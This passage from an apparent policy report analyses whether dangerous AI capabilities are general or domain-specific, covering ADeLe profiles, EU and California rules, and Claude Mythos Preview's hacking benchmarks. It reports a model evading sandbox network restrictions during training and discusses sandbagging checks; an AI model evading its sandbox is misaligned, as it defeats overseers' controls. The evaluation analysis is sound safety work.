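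Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions. It answered 62% of them correctly, but Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower its score to below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level of difficulty wouldn't change.

The 18 abilities make up the model's profile, which an evaluator can compare with the demands of a new task. Suppose that diagnosing a failed virus culture demands level 3 in natural science and level 4 in identifying relevant information, and that a model's abilities are 4.5 and 2, respectively. The evaluator should expect the model to fail because it is too weak at identifying relevant information. More training in biology wouldn't help much, but practice at finding the relevant details in a messy record might.

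### How well the ratings predict success

To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using each question's ratings and whether the model had answered it correctly. They compared these predictors with two others that used only the text of the questions. One relied on average word meanings, and the other was a language model with 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned for this task.

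The table gives the average *AUROC*, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
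| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings were most useful for benchmarks that were new to the predictor, which is where an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would need them. However, the benchmarks were public, and the language models may well have trained on them. The results therefore show that ADeLe can extrapolate from one set of tests to another, but not that the models can handle tasks unlike those in their training.

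The average also hides a large drop for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. The shortage would be worse for current models, which are much stronger than o1.

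The profile alone predicts less well than the trained predictor. Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple formula that turns each gap between ability and demand into a probability:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(demand − ability))

In the virus example, this gives 82% for natural science and 12% for identifying relevant information. The formula combines the values for all 18 dimensions and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the trained predictor on familiar tasks. An evaluator who has only a published profile should expect an AUROC closer to 0.76.

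Much of the predictability also has little to do with ability. Volume, atypicality and guessability alone gave an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks, but only 0.64 on new benchmarks. The cognitive and knowledge ratings without those three gave 0.83 and 0.73, so they add predictive power, especially on new benchmarks.

### The case against factor analysis

In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI models. The structure of human abilities is stable over time, but developers keep replacing old models with new ones. A factor can also capture only the ways in which models differ. If every model could write working malware, or none could, malware writing would explain none of the variation in scores, so no factor would represent it. A fixed scale doesn't have this problem, because it measures each model against the tasks.

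The essay's other objection is that factor analysis needs a wide range of tests, which psychologists took decades to develop. It cites the disagreement between Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors in language models' scores, and Ilić, who found one soon afterwards. The team thinks Epoch AI's index has the same weakness, since its scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added.

The point about shared abilities is a strong one for assessing danger, because the most worrying ability might be one that all the leading models have. The team also says that models can't both have only one to three underlying capabilities and be uneven in what they do well. This is less convincing, because even a large general factor leaves some of the variance unexplained.

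ADeLe's 18 dimensions may not be 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues predicted results on new benchmarks almost as well with six of the ratings as with all of them (0.742 against 0.747). Because few questions test one ability in isolation, a model's profile also depends on the mix of questions, though not on other models.

### The rater and the missing abilities

ADeLe's results depend heavily on GPT-4o's judgement. To check it, five of the paper's authors applied the rubrics to 900 samples, 50 for each dimension, and discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and their consensus ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. This is reassuring for ordinary questions, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardest questions were beyond the raters' expertise, so the check is weakest at the expert level, where most of the danger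 lies.

GPT-4o also helped to remove faulty questions and grade answers, and it was one of the 15 models tested. Its results were the easiest to predict. GPT-4o's ratings of the test questions can't fully explain this, because its results were also the easiest to predict from word meanings, without any ratings. Another possible cause is that the researchers discarded questions when two graders could not agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

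A language model may also refuse to rate dangerous material. The researchers dropped 171 questions that had no usable rating, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had blocked them. Losing these hardly matters for ordinary exam questions, but an evaluator rating questions about pathogens could lose many of the ones she cared about most.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe* examined profiles for 21 models and found that at least one model had passed level 5 on every dimension. No question is rated above 5, so any higher ability score is extrapolated from how reliably a model answers questions that are easy for it. The test also uses only text and gives models no tools, so it can't measure whether a model can break into a network.

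The Policy Lab also explains how the method can mismeasure a model with uneven abilities. Suppose a model has a true ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science. It fails a question that demands level 4 mathematics and level 3 science because it lacks the scientific knowledge. The method counts this as a failure in mathematics, where the demand was highest, and leaves the question out when estimating the model's science ability. A specialised model would have this kind of uneven profile.

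ADeLe also has no rubric for planning and sequential decision-making, although the researchers adapted its cognitive rubrics from a list of 14 abilities that includes it. An evaluator therefore can't tell from an ADeLe profile, however broad it looks, whether the ability behind a successful break-in would also help with a biological experiment.

### "Significant generality" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many other products. This definition is close to the behavioural criterion because it concerns what a model can do. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount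 of data, should count as general.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more precise indicator. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. A common estimate of training compute is

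FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They had well over the billion parameters given in the recital but used less than a quarter of the training compute given in the guidelines.

A model below the indicator's compute threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually general, and one above it can be too narrow. For example, the Commission says a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even though it produces text and used ten times the threshold compute. Models trained with the same amount of compute to play chess or model the weather don't count either, but they also lack the listed types of output.

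These examples are easy because transcription is clearly one task. The guidelines contain no test for harder cases, such as a model that writes and repairs software but does little else. The Commission's "digital omnibus" of November 2025, which mainly proposed changes to the timetable for high-risk systems, did not include a new definition.

The Act's strictest duties, including adversarial testing and the assessment of severe risks, apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", so a model too narrow to meet the definition is exempt from them, however dangerous it is. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

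### A proposed test of generality

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed a way to test for generality directly. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and it isn't official policy. All four authors also worked on ADeLe, the method they recommend.

They chose four cognitive domains from the same list of 14:

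- attention and search, such as finding relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, such as generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Planning is again left out. Burden and colleagues consider these four a minimum and accept that other choices would be defensible.

An assessor would first decide exactly what to test, including any tools the model may use. She would then exclude models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks through text, speech or a few worked examples. She would test the remaining models in each domain under fixed conditions and without human help, and check for contamination and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A model's score in a domain would be the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, converted to a scale based on human performance. Finally,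 she would combine the four domain scores.

Converting to a human scale would be laborious. If only one person in 100,000 can answer a level 5 question, confirming this directly would require testing about 100,000 people. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on moderately difficult questions and extrapolating, or recruiting experts for the hard ones. Either method is workable, but would leave the scale least certain for the strongest models.

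The way of combining scores can decide the verdict. Take an invented model with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) | 0.52 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | 4 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) | 0.30 | No |
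| At least three domains pass | Three scores reach 0.5 | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| All domains pass | Three scores reach 0.5 | 3 of 4 | No |

With the arithmetic mean, strong domains make up for a weak one. The harmonic mean depends most on the weakest domain, so only models that are competent throughout get the label. Neither is correct in general. Most users would still call a model general-purpose if it were weak at mathematics, but probably not if it couldn't understand instructions.

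Burden and colleagues applied all three means to the 15 real language models from the ADeLe study, using the original scale of demand levels, and the results usually differed by less than 0.1. GPT-4o, for example, scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84. But these were all general language models with fairly even profiles, and the choice of mean would matter for lopsided ones.

The threshold made much more difference. By the arithmetic mean, eight of the models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a threshold, but they say 4.0 seems to capture models that people intuitively consider general, such as GPT-4o. By their own figures, GPT-4o falls just short of 4.0, while a 14-billion-parameter model based on Qwen and trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 passes with 4.13.

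Llama 3.1 405B also falls below the 4.0 threshold, at 3.73. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, which is above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A regulator who adopted 4.0 would therefore have to conclude that a model trained with enough compute for the Act's strictest class wasn't general-purpose. With a threshold of 3.5, it would count as general-purpose, but so would a model with 7 billion parameters.

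Burden and colleagues justify using ADeLe partly by its predictive power, saying it "routinely achieved AUROC scores of 0.85 or higher". In the original study, its predictions reached that level for only 5 of the 15 models on familiar tasks, and for none on new benchmarks. ADeLe still did better than the alternatives on unfamiliar material, but a company would have good grounds to challenge a close decision that went against it.

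### California's law and the 2023 US order

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a *foundation model* as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. The law's catastrophic-risk duties apply to developers of frontier models, and the most demanding apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

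Only the condition about adaptability resembles the behavioural criterion. The design condition depends on what the developer intended, and the data condition depends on what went into training. The data condition differs from the training criterion because a model trained on a broad data set could still owe its hacking ability entirely to the hacking material in that data.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took a different approach, setting a lower reporting threshold for biology models. Companies had to report to the government on the training and testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were temporary, until officials could write better ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

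The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" called for broad training data and use in a wide range of contexts, which is hard to reconcile with its lower threshold for models of biological sequences. The drafters evidently thought breadth was the wrong test for this hazard. Like the training criterion, the lower threshold relied on the content of the training data, but it treated narrow data as a reason for more scrutiny.

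| Rule | Test of breadth | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Competence at a wide range of tasks | 10^23 as an indicator of generality; 10^25 for presumed systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Broad data, general design and adaptability | 10^26 |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | None in the biological threshold | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |

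Compute is a poor measure of breadth by either criterion. It measures the amount of training, and a developer can use 10^24 operations to train a model on chess as easily as on general text. Regulators use it because a company knows the figure before training ends and can't easily dispute it, whereas a test like ADeLe requires a finished model and a lot of judgement.

### Hazards outside a test of breadth

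Evo 2, the genome model trained without eukaryotic viruses, shows how much the choice of test matters. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 9 trillion letters of DNA, so training took about 2 × 10^24 operations. That is around 20 times the biological threshold in the 2023 order, which President Trump had revoked a month before the model's release, but about a fiftieth of California's threshold.

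Evo 2 exceeds the compute threshold in the EU guidelines but produces DNA sequences instead of language, images or video. It is arguably general within biology, since it works on genomes from every branch of life. But it would probably fail the second step of the test that Burden and colleagues propose, because users cannot instruct it to do a legal or mathematical task. Failing there would exclude it before anyone had assessed what it could do with a virus.

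Laws based on breadth have a reasonable defence. A general model has far more users than a genome model, and it offers more routes to harm than legislators could list in advance. It can also guide a novice through a task in plain language, while a genome model is of little use to someone who can't interpret its output or work in a laboratory. If a regulator can supervise only a few dozen models, it makes sense to start with the broad ones.

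The defence is weaker for an attacker who is already an expert and needs help with just one difficult step. A specialised model could supply that step without being able to hold a conversation. Similarly, a language model that could only find flaws in industrial control software would resemble the Commission's transcription example, and its developer could argue that it was too narrow for the Act's rules on general-purpose models. But most hacking models start from a general model and keep many of its other skills, so the gap in the rules is probably smaller for hacking than for biology.

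The 2023 order's biological threshold covered part of the biology gap, but a developer could have avoided it by adding enough ordinary text that biological sequences made up less than half of the training data. The threshold would also have missed small models. A protein model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a fifth of the threshold, and a low operation count is weak evidence of how well the model handles one family of viruses.

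A law that classifies models by breadth can also miss the effects of safety work. Any rule based on compute or general ability would treat O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models alike, although only the unfiltered ones had learned the facts relevant to biological weapons. A regulator would have to test the models in that hazardous domain to tell them apart.

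## The case of hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public, largely because the model was so good at attacking software. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. Outsiders have disputed Anthropic's claim about where the ability came from, which makes this a good case for trying both criteria.

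Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking abilities. They attributed these to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements made the model better at both fixing and exploiting flaws. If they are right, and hacking counts as its own domain, the ability is general under the training criterion.

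### The size of the jump

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, a working attack that uses it. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws. It found a number of them in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts.

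Anthropic also ran the models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that tests open-source software automatically. Each model had one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic graded the worst crash it caused on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview reached tier 1 or 2 in 595 cases, a little more than twice as many as either of the other models. It reached tier 3 or 4 in a handful of cases and tier 5, which neither of the others had reached, in ten.

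Simple elicitation was enough to produce these results. To search for unknown flaws, the researchers used simple supporting software and a prompt that essentially asked the model to find a security flaw in the program. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

### What an unknown flaw rules out

A model that exploits a published flaw may be relying on a description of it in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore had Mythos Preview look for flaws that nobody had reported. They argue that such a flaw can't have appeared in the training data, so the discovery must be genuine. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had tested intensively.

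This argument rules out the possibility that the model memorised the particular flaw, but the model could still have learned the pattern. The flaws Anthropic described were mainly memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Programmers have found and fixed a great many such errors in public, so finding another may be only local generalisation in Chollet's sense. Epoch AI says that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but reported no entirely new classes of flaw.

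Anthropic's choices partly explain the concentration on memory errors, which its researchers knew well and could confirm automatically. They report that the model also found many *logic flaws*, in which a program runs normally but allows something its designers meant to forbid, such as logging in without a password. Because logic flaws don't cause a crash, automated tools tend to miss them and developers can't generate practice problems for them as easily. They are therefore better evidence that the model's ability is broad, but most were still unpatched, and Anthropic gave few details.

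*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) provides more evidence. One test used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. All 12 were reported after the training cutoff of every model tested, and only Mythos Preview succeeded at all of them. On ExploitBench, it exploited 21 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run code of its choice. One of the benchmark's designers wrote that one exploit followed a plan he had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex, and that there was no public information on the technique. That exploit is hard to explain as recall, although it is one striking case among many attempts.

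### Was there direct training on security tasks?

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning on security tasks, perhaps for the first time. This is speculation without inside information, but it is plausible because success at hacking tasks is easy to check automatically and open-source software provides almost unlimited targets. Anthropic also already had the tools to train models on coding tasks, and hacking tests it could have turned into training tasks. MiMo-V2.6's developers have openly trained a model in much this way.

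The argument relies on Mythos Preview's scores, which improved enormously in hacking, substantially in software engineering, and less in most other areas. Making a model larger usually improves many skills moderately, so an unusually large gain in one skill suggests that the developer worked on it. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* likewise describes Mythos as an outlier in hacking relative to its other capabilities.

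But a general improvement can also produce a spike, because success on a long task depends heavily on how reliably a model performs each step. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, an ordinary coding task takes three, and every step has to succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of the exploits (0.8²⁰) and 51% of the coding tasks (0.8³). If its reliability rises to 95% per step, those figures become 36% and 86%. The same improvement multiplies its success at exploits by about 30 and its success at coding by less than two. The numbers in this example are invented, and real models can retry a failed step, but a jump from 2 exploits to 181 doesn't by itself require any special training.

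Mythos Preview may also have practiced hacking during training without anyone intending it. *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that the model got around network restrictions to take a shortcut in about 0.01% of training episodes. The post estimates that training involved at least 100 million episodes, which would mean about 10,000 successful evasions, many of them probably rewarded. Its author is around 70% confident that this practice contributed to the model's hacking ability. Commenters replied that a good programmer needs little extra practice to hack, and that the evasions were probably too similar to teach much. Either way, a developer can truthfully say it didn't explicitly train a model to hack even if the model did some hacking during training.

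Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing the share of Mythos Preview's training tasks that involved finding or exploiting flaws, including any bought from contractors, and the number of times training rewarded an evasion. Hacking scores from snapshots taken during training would also help. A sharp rise after security tasks were introduced would favour the rival explanation, while a steady rise alongside programming scores would favour Anthropic's. The most convincing evidence would be the hacking scores of a second version of the model trained without security tasks.

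### Claude Opus 5 as a partial control

Anthropic has since released a model that allows a fairly close version of such a comparison. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, states that the company "intentionally avoided" training that model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. It doesn't state whether the company did the same for the Mythos models. Naming only the Opus models doesn't show that the Mythos models were trained on such tasks, because Anthropic was explaining why Opus 5 was safe to release widely and so had reason to mention the choice either way.

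Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic describes as only modestly better at hacking. All the models took these tests with safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
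| Firefox, working exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The difference between the two Opus models is the best evidence for Anthropic's original explanation. Anthropic didn't deliberately train either one on security tasks, yet the newer model wrote six times as many Firefox exploits. General improvement can apparently produce a large jump in exploit writing.

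Avoiding security tasks doesn't remove security text from the training data, and a model trained on the public web has presumably read a great deal about hacking. Opus 5 also learned from synthetic data generated by other models, which could have passed on some of their skill. Its knowledge runs to May 2026, after Mozilla had patched the Firefox flaws, so it may have read about a few of them. These possibilities weaken the result but probably don't explain all of it, especially as the score also doubled on OSS-Fuzz, where the model has to find flaws in fully patched software.

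The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. The tie on OSS-Fuzz fits this, although 80% may be close to the most any model could achieve on those targets. The 4 to 13 split in complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz might be due to chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time if the two models were equally likely to produce each of the 17 exploits. The Firefox gap, 52% against 88%, is much too large to be due to chance.

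Extra security training would explain why Mythos 5 writes better exploits, but so would greater size or a better memory for obscure technical detail. Reliability over many steps probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Opus 5 matches or beats Anthropic's other leading models on several tests of long coding and office tasks. Opus 5 seems to lack something that matters particularly for exploits. This modestly favours the idea that Anthropic trained the Mythos models on security, but comparing two whole models can't isolate the cause.

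Weaker evidence suggests that Anthropic can also limit hacking ability. *Claude Opus 4.7 cyber safeguards verification program* reports that the company tried to reduce that model's offensive skill during training. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI lists the older Opus 4.6 at 74%, so Opus 4.7 did not improve on it. If the intervention caused that, hacking is at least partly separable from other skills. However, the intervention may have reduced the model's willingness to attack software rather than its ability to do so.

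### Ahead of the trend in exploits

Epoch AI assembled the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into the Cyber ECI described earlier. It then compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

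Some observers had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good, partly because Anthropic had given testers two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, while the one that went to Project Glasswing in April was much stronger. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the older benchmarks, which made any difference between them hard to see.

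A model can be ahead of the trend in hacking without being unusually good at hacking for its general level. If Mythos Preview was also 7 months ahead in mathematics, coding and everything else, its domain residual would be about zero, and general improvement could explain the result. Epoch AI measured the lead against a trend over time, so its figure supports Anthropic's claim that the jump was large but doesn't show what caused it.

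GPT-5.5's performance doesn't show the cause either. gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 ties Claude Mythos* reports that AISI found the two models performed similarly on a simulated company network and warned that hacking ability was emerging from general gains in AI. We would expect similar results from a second company if general progress drives hacking ability, but they would also be unsurprising if both companies had begun training on security tasks, as competitors often do.

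### An unclear gain in finding flaws

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. It knew of no unsaturated benchmark for this, so it looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and organisations might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent that much on searching with an older model.

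Results from the security company AISLE support the same conclusion. It reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's ability. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding one, which also requires working out which of perhaps thousands of files to look at and discarding false alarms. But a defender or attacker can run a cheap model on every file, so a better model's advantage may be smaller in practice than its reputation suggests.

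Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test. It is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had.

One program is a small sample, and it may have had few flaws left to find. Still, the verdict fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in judging how serious a flaw is and in raising fewer false alarms, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. The clearest jump is therefore in exploit writing, which is also where Opus 5 still trails Mythos 5. Any explanation of the jump needs to account for exploit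 writing in particular, and general statements about "cyber capability" tend to hide this.

### From planted routes to unplanned ones

AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can combine such skills. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In July, Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts, and AISI judged it about as capable as the Mythos models at attacking small, weakly defended networks. So a model apparently doesn't need deliberate security practice to carry out that kind of attack.

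Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers. The stronger April version later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. By July no other model had completed it, not even Mythos 5, which scored higher on hacking benchmarks overall. A model's general hacking ability evidently does not fully predict how it will do on an unfamiliar kind of network.

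AISI built these ranges with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, linked into a route that a model could follow. A model trained on many descriptions of typical company networks could do well by checking for the usual mistakes. Zero Energy, the range described at the beginning, has no planted route, yet both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. AISI concluded that both Astra models had found attack paths it had not intentionally created.

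This is stronger evidence of breadth than success at The Last Ones, because the designers hadn't chosen the solution in advance. But OpenAI has its own set of 15 simulated networks for testing, and outsiders can't tell whether it trained the models on similar ones.

GPT-6 Astra's scores in other subjects don't establish whether its hacking ability came from targeted training or general improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, alongside near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, which suggests a broad improvement. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model came last among those compared on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and third on an index of coding agents, and that it stood out most in offensive security. These uneven results are a reason to suspect targeted training, though general improvement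 can also produce a spike in one area.

Other tests show the limits of this ability. noze also reports that the model's score on ExploitBench fell from 100% to 39% on the version OpenAI rebuilt from the latest three months of flaws. Some of that drop could come from familiarity with the older flaws, but not all of it should count as memorisation, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit, or impossible in some cases. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security-testing company Irregular, found that the model's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws rose to 100%, from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at *evasion*, or avoiding detection, hardly changed, at 52% against 51%. It also couldn't break into fully hardened targets. If a single general ability drove everything an attacker does, evasion should have improved too, unless something about the evasion tasks held both models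 back.

### The verdict under each criterion

If hacking is treated as its own domain, the classification under the training criterion differs between parts of the skill. Finding flaws and attacking weakly defended networks are probably general, meaning that a model can do both well without deliberate practice at security tasks. The evidence for this is moderately strong, but it depends on Anthropic's account of how it trained Opus 5. It is still unclear whether exploit writing at the level of the Mythos models is general. General improvement accounts for a lot of it, and security training may account for the rest. Nobody has tested whether a model would still have any of these skills if security text were removed from its training data. If the domain is all of programming, the whole ability is almost certainly domain-specific.

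The behavioural criterion gives a firmer answer because it doesn't depend on how Anthropic or OpenAI trained the models. Mythos Preview succeeded against browsers, operating systems, smart contracts and a simulated company network, and found flaws that nobody had reported. Its hacking ability is therefore general within software, however much it trained on security tasks. The same is true of the Astra models, though with slightly less confidence given how much GPT-6 Astra's score fell on recent flaws. For all these models, the evidence is weaker for industrial equipment and for networks with people defending them. These results are not evidence that the ability extends to biology or persuasion.

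## What each classification changes in a dangerous-capability evaluation

Calling a capability domain-specific or general is useful only if it changes what an evaluator does next. She has to decide which models to test, in which domains and how often, how to read a low score, and which safeguards to recommend. If she were sure of the classification, she would make roughly these choices:

| Decision | Domain-specific capability | General capability |
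|---|---|---|
| Which models to test | Models trained on the domain, including small specialised ones | Any model whose overall ability has clearly risen |
| Which domains to test | That domain, in depth | Every listed hazard, plus a search for unlisted ones |
| When to retest | After more training in the domain | After any large rise in overall ability |
| What a low score shows | Nothing about other domains | Possibly that something is hiding the ability, if general scores are high |
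| Which safeguards fit | Refusals and monitoring for that domain, perhaps data removal | Control over access to the whole model and its weights |

The behavioural criterion matters most for choosing which domains to test, and the training criterion matters most for deciding whether to remove data. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability is general within software, so an evaluator should try the model on kinds of software that earlier tests didn't cover, whether or not Anthropic trained it on security tasks.

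### Hazards outside the usual list

If dangerous abilities are general, a model that has improved a lot overall may have become dangerous in several domains at once, including some for which nobody has written a test. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests in two such areas: intelligence targeting (working out who people are and where they are) and software for conventional weapons.

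In one targeting test, models had to say where 6,000 social-media photos were taken, without searching the web or reading the files' location data. In another, they estimated the home locations of 1,697 anonymised Twitter users from a week of posts, this time with a search tool. For the weapons tests, they wrote flight software for a simulated drone. The main task was to hit a vehicle, and a model could revise its code after each of 12 launches. The table gives results for five models, including Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download:

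| Model | Photos, median error | Home locations, median error | Launches that hit the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26.4 km | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 0.7% |

The abilities behind these results don't seem specific to spying or weapons. Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead on photos to better vision and knowledge of the world. Opus 5 did best with the drone partly because it wrote a small physics model to test its code before flying. An evaluator who looked only at hacking and biology would have missed both results.

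The models rank differently from task to task. Mythos Preview's typical error on photos was about a fifth of Opus 5's, but Opus 5 hit the vehicle more often. A jump in overall ability is therefore a good reason to run tests like these, although it predicts their results poorly.

Anthropic doesn't say that a jump in ability prompted the tests, which it published alongside a threat report. The report (Anthropic, 2026) describes misuse of the company's models in seven areas, including surveillance and conventional weapons, between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, the cases didn't involve its most capable models. The company added classifiers to block requests for weapons development only after finding such misuse. A rule that tied the search for new hazards to overall ability might have led to the tests sooner, but someone would still have had to identify drones as a hazard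 to test for.

### General triggers in company frameworks

Developers already use some general triggers. For example, the Frontier Model Forum describes a relative capability assessment, in which a developer can clear a new model by showing that it is broadly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards. The developer can also clear it by showing that it is about as capable as a model that particular safeguards made safe, and applying the same safeguards.

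This saves a lot of testing, but it relies on general scores predicting scores on hazardous tasks. A company could fine-tune a mid-sized model on virology and then clear it because its average score was still below the older model's. The Forum's example for biological risk compares models on biology benchmarks, which is safer, but a biology benchmark may still miss the particular skill an attacker lacks.

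In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a general index to look for acceleration. It built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then fitted two straight lines to the scores of its leading models over time and calculated

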